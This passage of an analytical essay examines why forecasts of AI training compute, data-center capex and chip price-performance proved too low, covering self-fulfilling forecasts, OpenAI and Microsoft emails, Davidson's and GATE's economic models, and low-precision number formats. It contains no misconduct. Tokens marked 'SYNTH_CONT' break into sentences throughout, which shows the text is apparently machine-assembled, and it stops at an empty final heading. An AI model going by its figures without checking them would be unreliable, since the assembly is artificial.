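Capex and the cost of the largest training run could therefore each double without a visible change in the other. Spending may also be shifting toward serving. The market-research firm Dell'Oro Group said in 2026 that training accounted for a significant share of AI investment but that serving would probably drive more of it in future. If so, a forecaster who applied the growth rate of capex to training runs would overestimate how fast their cost would grow.

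### Did the old trend need the surge?

If training compute grew at the same rate before and after ChatGPT, forecasters who were too low erred by predicting a slowdown, not by missing an acceleration. The XPT participants who believed in a $10 million plateau were clearly predicting a slowdown, as were the Metaculus professionals, who forecast growth of 2.3× a year.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models grew through three factors. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and bought chips that were 1.41 times as fast. If the number of chips had stopped rising, training compute would still have grown about 2.2× a year. That is close to the professionals' forecast, although they may have reached it in some other way.

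The surge in investment may have allowed the old trend to continue by paying for more chips. This is plausible for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which depend on investors and customers for money. OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company would probably have struggled to fund that growth if ChatGPT had attracted little interest.

This explanation is less convincing for the hyperscalers. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much as the portion of its value that the training run used up. At that ratio, a $400 million run would need about $8 billion of hardware, or 5% of the five companies' combined capex in 2023, before the surge. A company the size of Alphabet could have bought that hardware by cutting back elsewhere, and could have used it for other work afterward. ChatGPT may have made these companies more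 willing to spend money they already had.

A forecaster in 2022 could have seen from AI companies' budgets that they could afford a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. It was much harder to judge whether any company would choose to pay for one. ChatGPT's success is relevant to that choice, so the defense that it changed the conditions behind the forecasts has some force, even though training compute shows no break in trend. But a forecaster who expected past growth to continue would have predicted training compute well without foreseeing ChatGPT. Growth of 4× a year from GPT-3 gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ for that December. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, released in those months, used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP respectively.

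That calculation uses a growth rate estimated with later data. A forecaster limited to models released before GPT-3 would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the ten largest. Over the 2.8 years to GPT-4's release, these rates give about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4's training compute is between the two, so a forecast from the older data would have been within a factor of about four.

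Training compute can't grow this fast forever, because it can outgrow the total supply of computing power only by taking a larger share of it. If Anthropic and OpenAI have a 20% share and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% of the supply within five years. After that, growth of 4× a year would require capital spending, already near $1 trillion, to more than double each year. The slowdown that people forecast in 2022 will probably come, but later than they expected.

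### Industry analysts also expected a slowdown

Most XPT participants were not specialists in data centers, but specialists with better information, forecasting over shorter periods, made a similar mistake. In February 2025, Dell'Oro Group forecast in *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* (2025) that worldwide capital spending on data centers would pass $1 trillion by 2029. That August, the firm raised its figure for 2029 to $1.2 trillion in *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025).

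Early in 2026 Fibre Systems, a trade magazine, reported that Dell'Oro expected spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026 and reach $1.7 trillion by 2030. Dell'Oro later said that spending would pass $1 trillion in 2026. In about a year, the expected date of the first trillion-dollar year had moved from 2029 to 2026.

The earlier forecast of 21% annual growth from 2024, reaching $1.2 trillion in 2029, implies spending of about $680 billion in 2026. The later forecast of more than $1 trillion is nearly 50% higher. By August 2026, Dell'Oro Group had raised its forecast for 2030 to over $3 trillion (*AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*, 2026). It attributed part of that increase to higher commodity costs, so not all of the additional spending will buy more computing power.

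Stock analysts also underestimated the hyperscalers' capex. Goldman Sachs found that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20% for the year, but capex grew more than 50% both times. The economist Joe Brusuelas told Axios that the companies' plans for 2025 had exceeded expectations by an "unusual order of magnitude" (*The AI investment surge is getting even bigger*, 2026). Estimates for 2026 then rose by more than two-thirds in less than a year.

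| Date of estimate | Hyperscaler capex in 2026 | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $465 billion | Analyst consensus |
| December 2025 | $527 billion | Analyst consensus |
| January 2026 | $539 billion | Goldman Sachs' own forecast |
| May 2026 | $755 billion | Analyst consensus |
| August 2026 | $799 billion | First-half spending plus analysts' estimate for the second half |

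The January forecast, reported by Fortune (2026), was for 36% growth in 2026 and 17% in 2027. Analysts repeatedly expected growth to slow soon. In late 2025, when capex was growing 75% a year, they expected the rate to drop to 49% within a quarter and to 25% by the end of 2026. FactSet (2026) observes that the expected date of peak growth keeps moving later.

Forecasts for individual companies were sometimes much further off. In August 2025 Wall Street expected Google's capex to rise by only $9 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar. Alphabet, its parent company, later planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, over $100 billion more than in 2025. Barron's found that estimates for the five companies' 2027 capex had risen 183% on average, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade.

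None of these forecasts came with a range, so none counts as a miss. They are also not fully independent of one another or of the companies. FactSet notes that analysts revised their estimates in line with the companies' guidance, and that guidance was often too low. For example, Alphabet's $205 billion replaced an earlier maximum of $190 billion.

Extending the recent trend gave a more accurate forecast. In early 2026, Epoch AI projected $770 billion in capex for the year by assuming that growth would continue at about 70%, and noted that company statements and analysts pointed to slower growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found spending on track with that projection in June. Epoch AI's total includes finance leases, so the dollar amounts aren't fully comparable with the analysts' figures. Capex now seems likely to grow by more than 90% in 2026, so the 70% assumption was also too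 low, but it was much closer than Goldman Sachs' 36%.

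## Forecasts and demonstrations that helped cause the spending

The hyperscalers may have expected AI to pay off partly because of forecasts of what larger systems would do and partly because they saw what existing systems could already do. Either would create a feedback effect, in which forecasts or demonstrations of AI change the spending that forecasters are trying to predict.

### Whether a public forecast can be correct

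The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay. In his example, depositors hear a false rumor that a sound bank is about to fail, and their withdrawals cause it to fail. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If drivers hear that a road will be jammed, enough of them may take another route that the road stays clear.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false, according to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Herbert Simon's 1954 paper on election polls showed that this was too pessimistic.

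Both papers treat the outcome as a function of the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes this as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast and p is the outcome. A forecast is correct if R(P) = P. If the outcome has to be between 0 and 100, a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 100 can't be too low. So if the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast rises, at least one forecast in that range must be exactly right.

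Finding that forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. The outcome may also change abruptly as the forecast changes. Suppose companies will spend $80 billion on data centers if the published forecast is $50 billion or less, but only $20 billion if it is higher, because they fear a glut. Every forecast would then be wrong. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

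Perdomo proved that forecasters can get around abrupt changes by choosing their forecasts partly at random. In the example, a forecaster could choose at random between $50 billion and one dollar more. Spending would also average $50 billion, so the forecasts would be right on average, but each one would be off by $30 billion. Perdomo also shows that a forecast can pass demanding calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method relies on many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, but forecasters of AI spending see only a few outcomes.

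### The linear case

The arithmetic is easiest when the outcome responds to the forecast in a straight line:

y = a + bF

F is the published forecast, y is the outcome, and b is how much the outcome rises when the forecast rises by one unit. Setting y equal to F gives the self-consistent forecast:

F* = a / (1 − b)

Suppose a is $60 billion. The table shows the self-consistent forecast for several values of b, and what happens if the forecaster ignores the feedback and publishes $60 billion.

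| b | Self-consistent forecast, $ billions | Spending after a forecast of $60 billion, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40 | 30 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 108 |

If b is 1 or more, spending exceeds every forecast until companies run out of money or chips.

With b at 0.4, a forecaster could find the right answer by trial and error. The forecaster publishes $60 billion and observes $84 billion, then publishes $84 billion and observes $93.6 billion, and so on toward $100 billion. Each round multiplies the error by 0.4. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of correction in machine learning, where a company repeatedly retrains a model on data that the model's own predictions have altered. The paper calls the end point performatively stable, meaning that the predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people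 act on them.

The fact that predictions have reached a stable point doesn't show how strongly they affect outcomes. In an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the stable prediction is the same however strong that effect is. A forecaster's numbers may therefore keep coming true because the forecaster understood the world or because the forecasts influenced it.

Feedback also puts ranges in the wrong place. Suppose the forecaster is unsure about a and gives it an 80% range of $50–70 billion. If b is 0.4 and the forecaster ignores it, they publish that same range for spending. Companies respond to the middle of the range by spending $24 billion more, so the outcome has an 80% chance of being between $74 billion and $94 billion. The published range has only about a 4% chance of containing the outcome, even though its width was right. A forecaster who knew b would have published $90–110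 billion, which would have had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

If b is uncertain too, the range has to be wider. Even if a is exactly $60 billion, a forecast of $100 billion would lead to spending of $80 billion if b were 0.2 and $120 billion if b were 0.6.

### What feedback would need to explain

This example exaggerates the problem for anyone who forecasts from past spending, because past spending already includes the response to past forecasts. If b was 0.4 all along and earlier forecasts were about right, spending has been near $100 billion, not $60 billion. A forecaster who extends that record will be right without knowing about b. Feedback causes a miss only when it changes, for example because companies begin to plan around a more optimistic forecast. If that forecast is $200 billion, spending rises to $140 billion.

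When b is positive, a low forecast holds spending down, so a forecast that was too low can't have caused its own miss in this way. The XPT median of $35 million could not have pushed the cost of the largest training run up to $178 million, and few investors can have known about it anyway. If feedback explains the misses, AI companies and their investors must have been responding to something more optimistic than the forecasts that missed.

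Investors could have responded to demonstrations or to other forecasts. A demonstration shows what a certain amount of spending has already bought. GPT-3 showed that a model costing a few million dollars to train could write fluent text, and ChatGPT showed that the public wanted to use such models. A forecast estimates what further spending would buy. Scaling laws connect the two, because developers can use them to predict a large model's performance from the results of small ones.

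Demonstrations follow from earlier spending, so a modeler can derive them from variables already in the model. More compute produces more capable AI, which attracts more money. But the effect of a forecast depends on who reads and believes it, which no compute model includes.

### OpenAI's early emails

Some of the best evidence that a forecast influenced spending plans comes from OpenAI's early emails, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. OpenAI says its leaders began calculating in early 2017 how much compute they might need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year.

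In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published an email that Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, sent to Musk in July 2017. He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for hardware and $5–6 million to run for a year. He wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, but AGI could probably "be built with less than $10B in hardware".

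The email supported this request with forecasts, several of them badly wrong. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and deep learning hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. The $10 billion figure also looks low now that OpenAI has spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 alone, though that sum covers much more than hardware. Underestimating the total may have made it easier to win support for the project.

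In this email, Sutskever was asking for money as well as making predictions. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning a pattern from steering it, and Sutskever was trying to do both. The email shows that OpenAI's leaders were planning exponential growth in spending three years before Cotra's report, and that they based the plan on a forecast of compute needs.

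Musk gave OpenAI's nonprofit under $45 million and its other donors gave over $90 million, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024). These figures don't show that the forecast brought in the money. In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The forecast's first large effect may have been on OpenAI's legal structure. In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment and pay investors a limited return.

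OpenAI also chose which emails to publish while defending itself in court. Musk had accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasize that the cost of compute had forced the change.

The same emails contain evidence that demonstrations helped cause the spending. On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and added, "This is the triggering event." But he had discussed changing OpenAI's structure with co-founder Greg Brockman a month earlier. On 21 July he had also forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI, calling it perhaps "another reason to change course". The Dota victory may have affected the timing of the change more than the decision to make it.

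### Microsoft's reasons for investing

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was much less impressed by AI that played games. In June 2019 he wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI and the two AI laboratories at Google. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

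Scott admitted he had been "highly dismissive" while the laboratories competed at games, and called this a mistake. He began to take them seriously when they used the same computing infrastructure to build language models. Google had already shown how to build one called BERT, with 340 million parameters in its large version, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own copy. Scott concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded Scott's email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, saying it explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI the next month.

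Confino (2024), in Fortune, credits the email exchange with starting Microsoft's AI investment. The legible parts of Scott's email concern a competitor's lead and its effect on products. For example, Scott mentions that Google Search had gained ten percentage points on a measure of how well it answered questions. The legible parts contain no forecast of how profit or ability would grow with compute, but Scott may have included one, since black bars cover most of the email's four pages.

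Nadella's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 revealed more of Microsoft's reasoning, GeekWire reports. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella worried in an email that his company would end up in IBM's old position, with OpenAI in the role Microsoft had once played. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers and lost control of the market. He sent the email seven months before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot's success can't have prompted the plan.

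A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from its president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. This is closer to a forecast that could justify spending, but the $92 billion may have been the most Microsoft could receive rather than what Smith expected. OpenAI limited its investors' returns at the time, and the memo's footnote describes a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, which sounds like a contract term. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

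### Public statements

Company heads have also defended their capital spending in public. On an earnings call in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that training Llama 4 would probably take almost ten times as much compute as Llama 3, and that he would rather build capacity too early than too late. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the same month that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much.

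Zuckerberg used a forecast of compute needs to justify capital spending, as the feedback explanation predicts. Pichai's argument does not depend on such a forecast, since a company that fears losing its market may overbuild as insurance. Both were speaking to shareholders, who would have expected a justification whatever the real reason for the spending.

People who wanted AI development to slow down may have had some influence on the spending. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The post was short and may have been partly teasing. It also concerns the founding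 of AI companies, not how fast their spending later grew.

None of these emails and statements mentions Bio Anchors, Metaculus or any other published forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Some forecasts do address investors directly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and calls this scale of investment "potentially justified". It also lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for the trend to break, so the forecast depends partly on how investors judge forecasts like it.

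### Revenue and competition as rival explanations

Companies might have spent this money without any forecaster's influence. Growing revenue can justify buying more chips, but it came too late to explain the first years of the surge. Competition was there from the start and is the main theme of Scott's and Nadella's emails. Even Sutskever's 2017 email compares OpenAI's 600 graphics chips with an estimated 100,000 at Google Brain.

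Competition can produce the same pattern as a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose each of two companies spends $60 billion plus 40% of what it expects the other to spend. If both guess correctly, each spends $100 billion, which is 60 / (1 − 0.4). This is the formula for the self-consistent forecast, with the other company's spending in place of the forecast. Data on total spending therefore can't show whether companies were following a forecast or each other.

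The two causes can reinforce each other. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. A company that builds data centers to keep up with its competitors is a tracker, and one that holds back for fear of a glut is a hermit. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everyone is a tracker and believes a public forecast, the forecast can come true even though no correct private forecast was possible. Optimistic forecasts of AI spending could then strongly influence that spending, as long as most companies are more afraid of falling behind than of overbuilding.

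The documents suggest that forecasts mattered most at OpenAI between 2017 and 2019, when it had almost no revenue and needed a reason to ask for billions. Microsoft seems to have been responding mainly to what Google and OpenAI had built. By 2024 AI companies also had customers, and the effect of forecasts is very hard to separate from that of everything else.

### Moore's law as a target

The semiconductor industry is a clearer case, because its companies deliberately tried to make a forecast come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. From the early 1990s the industry published roadmaps based on the trend, which gave a date for each new generation of chips.

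These dates were useful because no company can make an advanced chip alone. A chipmaker needs new printing machines, materials and design software at the same time, and the suppliers have to start work years ahead. If they all plan for the same date, each can invest with more confidence that the others will be ready.

Companies also tried to beat the roadmap's dates. The 1994 roadmap scheduled the 180-nanometer generation for 2001, and the 1997 edition moved it up to 1999. Even here, the forecast worked partly through competition. Moore said in the mid-1990s that his law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with it.

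Planning could not overcome physical limits. The 2001 roadmap projected clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010, but they stalled at around 4 gigahertz because faster chips ran too hot. Feedback should be stronger for spending than for price-performance, because a company can raise its spending just by deciding to, at least until it runs out of money, chips or electricity. AI developers have no equivalent of the roadmap. Scaling laws indicate what a larger training run would achieve, but they don't set a date for it.

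### A jump in investment in Davidson's model

Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach model take spending growth as an input that doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, published by Open Philanthropy, investment responds to AI's capabilities. At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. When that share, weighted by economic value, reaches about 6%, investors "wake up" and spending starts to grow faster. Davidson estimates that the world pays about $50 trillion a year for human labor, so 6% is about $3 trillion.

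After wake-up, growth in resources for hardware research rises from about 4% a year to 17%, and growth in labor for AI software research rises from about 20% to 25%. Developers also start to use a rapidly growing share of the world's AI chips for the largest training run, until that share reaches a limit. Davidson based the faster rates partly on wartime munitions production and on US defense and space research after the Second World War.

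The jump in investment affects some inputs much sooner than others. A developer can put more chips into a training run right away, but price-performance depends on all the hardware research done so far. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative research spending yields roughly five doublings of price-performance. If growth in yearly research spending rises from 5% to 17%, growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach 10%. A surge in investment would therefore push spending above forecasts years before it had much effect on price-performance. The misses so far fit this pattern, but they also fit other explanations.

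Davidson's model set the wake-up too late. In a 2023 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave the model's date as about 2034 and already thought this "way too conservative". He also suspected that the real process would be gradual. Hyperscaler capex grew 55% in 2024, when AI companies' revenue was still in the billions. The model's threshold for wake-up concerns what AI could do rather than what it earns, but few people would claim that the AI of 2024 could readily have automated $3 trillion of work. Investors seem to have acted on what they expected AI to do later.

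Davidson notes that wake-up could happen because AI companies reinvest their revenue or because impressive demonstrations attract outside money. The model does not separate the two, so it can't show which one caused wake-up.

### Investment as an output in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, calculates spending instead of taking it as an input from the user. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware and research. The planner invests in AI because AI will automate work and raise future output, some of which then pays for more AI. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much automation each amount of compute will bring.

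Under these assumptions, the planner invests heavily long before AI produces much. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) puts investment in computing alone at more than 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that the optimal total investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion. If full automation would replace most of the $50 trillion a year that the world pays for labor, reaching it even slightly sooner is worth a great deal.

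GATE can also represent the effect of demonstrations. A user can make the planner unsure how far automation will go, and the planner then learns from results. Suppose it initially treats automation as equally likely to stop at 10% of tasks, stop at 30%, or continue to 100%. All three possibilities predict the same results until AI has automated 10% of tasks. When AI passes that point, the planner rules out the first possibility and considers the other two equally likely. When AI passes 30%, only full automation remains. The planner revises its spending each time, so a successful demonstration can cause a sudden rise in investment.

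Potlogea and Ho tried a version in which the planner saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30%. They also assumed that AI developers would capture only part of the benefit of their research. Together these changes lowered initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. They could not identify the main reason for the gap, but suggested possible causes such as expected regulation, the cost of automating physical work and investors' reluctance to depart from the norm.

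*GATE* acknowledges that its single planner leaves out competition between companies, which Microsoft's emails suggest was a major motive. It also leaves out published forecasts, because the planner learns only from results. Yet Potlogea and Ho took their simulations as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI, a message that could itself encourage investment.

Calculating investment inside a model also introduces new sources of error, because the modeler has to guess how valuable automation will be and what investors believe about it, instead of how fast spending will grow. GATE's $25 trillion for 2025 is about 60 times what the five hyperscalers spent on all capital projects that year. Epoch AI advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions, and the $25 trillion is what a well-informed planner should spend rather than what companies would. Still, the Direct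 Approach model's fixed range for spending growth came much closer to what happened.

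## Changes in what was being measured

Two of the units that forecasters used have since changed, although the explanations so far assume they stayed the same. A FLOP in AI training now usually uses numbers with far fewer bits than it did ten years ago, and a training run takes longer and includes more stages. Some forecasts may therefore look wrong partly because their outcomes were measured in different units.

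### Number formats

A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, several for an exponent and the rest for a fraction. The exponent bits determine how large or small the number can be, and the fraction bits determine how precise it is. Of the two common 16-bit formats, Google's bfloat16 trades some precision for a wider range.

| Format | Fraction bits | Nearest value to π | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
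| 64-bit | 52 | 3.141592653589793 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 32-bit | 23 | 3.1415927 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 10 | 3.140625 | 65,504 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 7 | 3.140625 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 3 | 3.25 | 448 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The 4-bit format has only 15 distinct values, which are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

Chips work faster with shorter numbers because the same wires can carry more numbers at once. A 512-bit connection can deliver eight 64-bit numbers at a time, or 128 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers also need smaller arithmetic circuits, so a designer can fit more circuits on the chip. Halving the bits therefore usually doubles the speed.

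Neural networks work fairly well with low-precision numbers, because each output adds up thousands of products whose rounding errors partly cancel. Low precision causes more trouble when training makes small changes to the parameters, because rounding can erase them. Just above 1, neighboring bfloat16 values are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1 leaves it at 1, however often training repeats the step. From about 2017, developers avoided this problem with mixed precision, in which the chip multiplies in 16 bits but training applies its updates to a 32-bit master copy of the parameters.

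In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that 8-bit training could work at large scale. It used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplication in training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks and gave each block its own scaling factor, so that one very large value would not force the rest toward zero. It kept sensitive parts of the model in formats with more bits. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

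In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in 4 bits, though some of its layers still used 16 bits. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against 62.62% for one trained in 8 bits. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was also using 4-bit training for two larger models planned for 2026.

The gains from using fewer bits can't continue for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 doubles speed twice, equal to five years of progress at the rate Cotra assumed, and there is little room to go below 4 bits. A forecaster who extends a price trend that includes format changes is counting on gains that will soon run out.

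### One chip, several prices

The price of computation depends heavily on the format. The H100 cost about $28,000 in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table combines that price with Nvidia's published peak speeds, and its last column assumes three years of continuous use at full speed. Tensor cores are circuits designed for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in AI training.

| Format on the H100 | Trillion operations per second | Price of one GFLOPS | FLOP per dollar |
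|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary circuits | 34 | $0.82 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 64-bit, tensor cores | 67 | $0.42 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 67 | $0.42 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 32-bit inputs rounded to 19 bits, tensor cores | 495 | $0.057 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989 | $0.028 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | $0.014 | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is 58 times the first. Halving the number of bits three times accounts for a factor of eight, and the remaining factor of about seven comes from tensor cores. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, but its successor, the B200, performs 9,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and half as many at 8 bits.

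The XPT's question about the price "of 1 GFLOPS with a widely-used processor" doesn't specify a number format. Unless the detailed rules did, two careful forecasters could have agreed about every chip on the market and still given very different answers. The top of the superforecasters' range for 2024 is about four times the bottom. Switching the H100 from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 8-bit changes its price-performance by a factor of 30, which could move an outcome from below the range to above it.

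The format also affects which processor looks cheapest. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale for $1,599 in October 2022, performs 82.6 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or about $0.019 per GFLOPS. That is about 22 times cheaper than the H100 at 32 bits, but only about three times cheaper at 16. One team quoted by Hadshar complained that many forecasters had relied on a Wikipedia table that left out dedicated AI hardware such as the H100. Those forecasters therefore predicted prices higher than those already available.

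Epoch AI's Direct Approach model probably had a format problem too. Its figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2023 assumes a $5,000 chip. Over a three-year life, that implies about 21 trillion operations a second, close to the 19.5 trillion an A100 performs with 32-bit numbers and far below the 312 trillion it performs with 16-bit numbers. The figure was still close to what OpenAI got for GPT-4, which was 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar if training used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $40 million. The calculation seems to have understated a chip's useful speed but left out idle time, servers and electricity, and these errors roughly canceled.

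Dividing a model's training compute by its training cost avoids the question of format. GPT-4 finished training in 2022, so two years of growth at 49% a year would raise its ratio from 5 × 10¹⁷ to about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ in 2024, which is inside the XPT range. However, the XPT asked about chip prices, not training costs, and both GPT-4 estimates are rough.

### Cotra's tenfold revision

A change of format could also produce a jump as large as Cotra's 2022 revision, from 4.0 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, but none of Cotra's three reasons for the revision concerned format.

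| Change | Factor | Share of the revision, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| A newer reference chip | 2.5 | 41% |
| Lower prices for large buyers | 2.5 | 41% |
| Chips running closer to peak speed | 1.5 | 18% |
| Number format | 1 | 0% |

Cotra's switch to a newer chip does not appear to have changed the number format being counted. The original reference chip, the V100, rented for about $1 an hour and ran at about a third of its peak speed. At its peak 16-bit speed of 125 trillion operations a second, that gives 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's 10¹⁷ for 2020. Its 32-bit speed gives only 1.9 × 10¹⁶, so Cotra was already counting 16-bit operations. The newer chip, the A100, has 2.5 times the V100's 16-bit speed, which matches the factor in Cotra's revision.

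Cotra anticipated the move to 8 bits. Hadshar quotes the 2020 report as estimating that deep learning could "gain a factor of ~2" by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit computation. The report listed this among several foreseeable improvements to silicon chips, along with a possible threefold saving from more efficient communication within the chip.

An H100 bought for $26,000 in 2025 and used for three years at half its peak speed would deliver 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at 16 bits and 3.6 × 10¹⁸ at 8 bits. Cotra's revised figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ is therefore about right for 8-bit training and too high by a factor of about two for 16-bit. The original 4.0 × 10¹⁷ would be too low in either format, even if servers, networking and electricity doubled the cost.

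### The supercomputer that came in slow

Metaculus asked about two kinds of computing power in its tournament with Our World in Data, and the forecasts were too low for one and too high for the other. Its professional forecasters' median for the largest training run by 2025 was about a seventeenth of Grok 4's estimated compute. Their median for the fastest supercomputer in 2025 was 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the public's was 4.5 × 10¹⁸. The fastest in November 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸.

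The supercomputer forecast was a sensible extrapolation. Metaculus quotes one professional who started from the 2022 record of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ and assumed it would grow 1.53× a year, the average since 2011, to reach 3.9 × 10¹⁸ in 2025. The record grew only 1.18× a year. The forecasters had also expected the race for AI to increase spending on faster supercomputers.

The race did bring in the money, but AI companies spent it on speed at lower-precision arithmetic, which the question didn't measure. The question relied on the TOP500 list, which ranks computers by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Engineers simulating weather or nuclear weapons often need that precision, but AI developers almost never do, so Nvidia now devotes less of its chips to 64-bit circuits. The B300, a 2025 AI chip, performs about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared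 with 34 trillion for the older H100.

A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets computers do most of the calculation in shorter number formats and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan reached 16.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on it in 2025, nine times its TOP500 speed. If Metaculus had used that benchmark, the professionals' forecast would have been a quarter of the actual result instead of more than double it.

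The format doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the TOP500 includes only computers whose owners submit results. Microsoft entered its Eagle system in 2023, and Eagle's 14,400 H100s averaged 39 trillion 64-bit operations a second each. The first version of xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100s in 2024. At the same speed per chip, it would have reached 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, almost exactly what the professionals forecast, though larger clusters usually lose some efficiency. The forecasters may have predicted the speed of the world's fastest computer nearly correctly but misjudged which computers would be on the list.

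Counting private AI clusters gives a very different trend. Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that each year the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5× and their hardware costs doubled.

### Weighting operations by length

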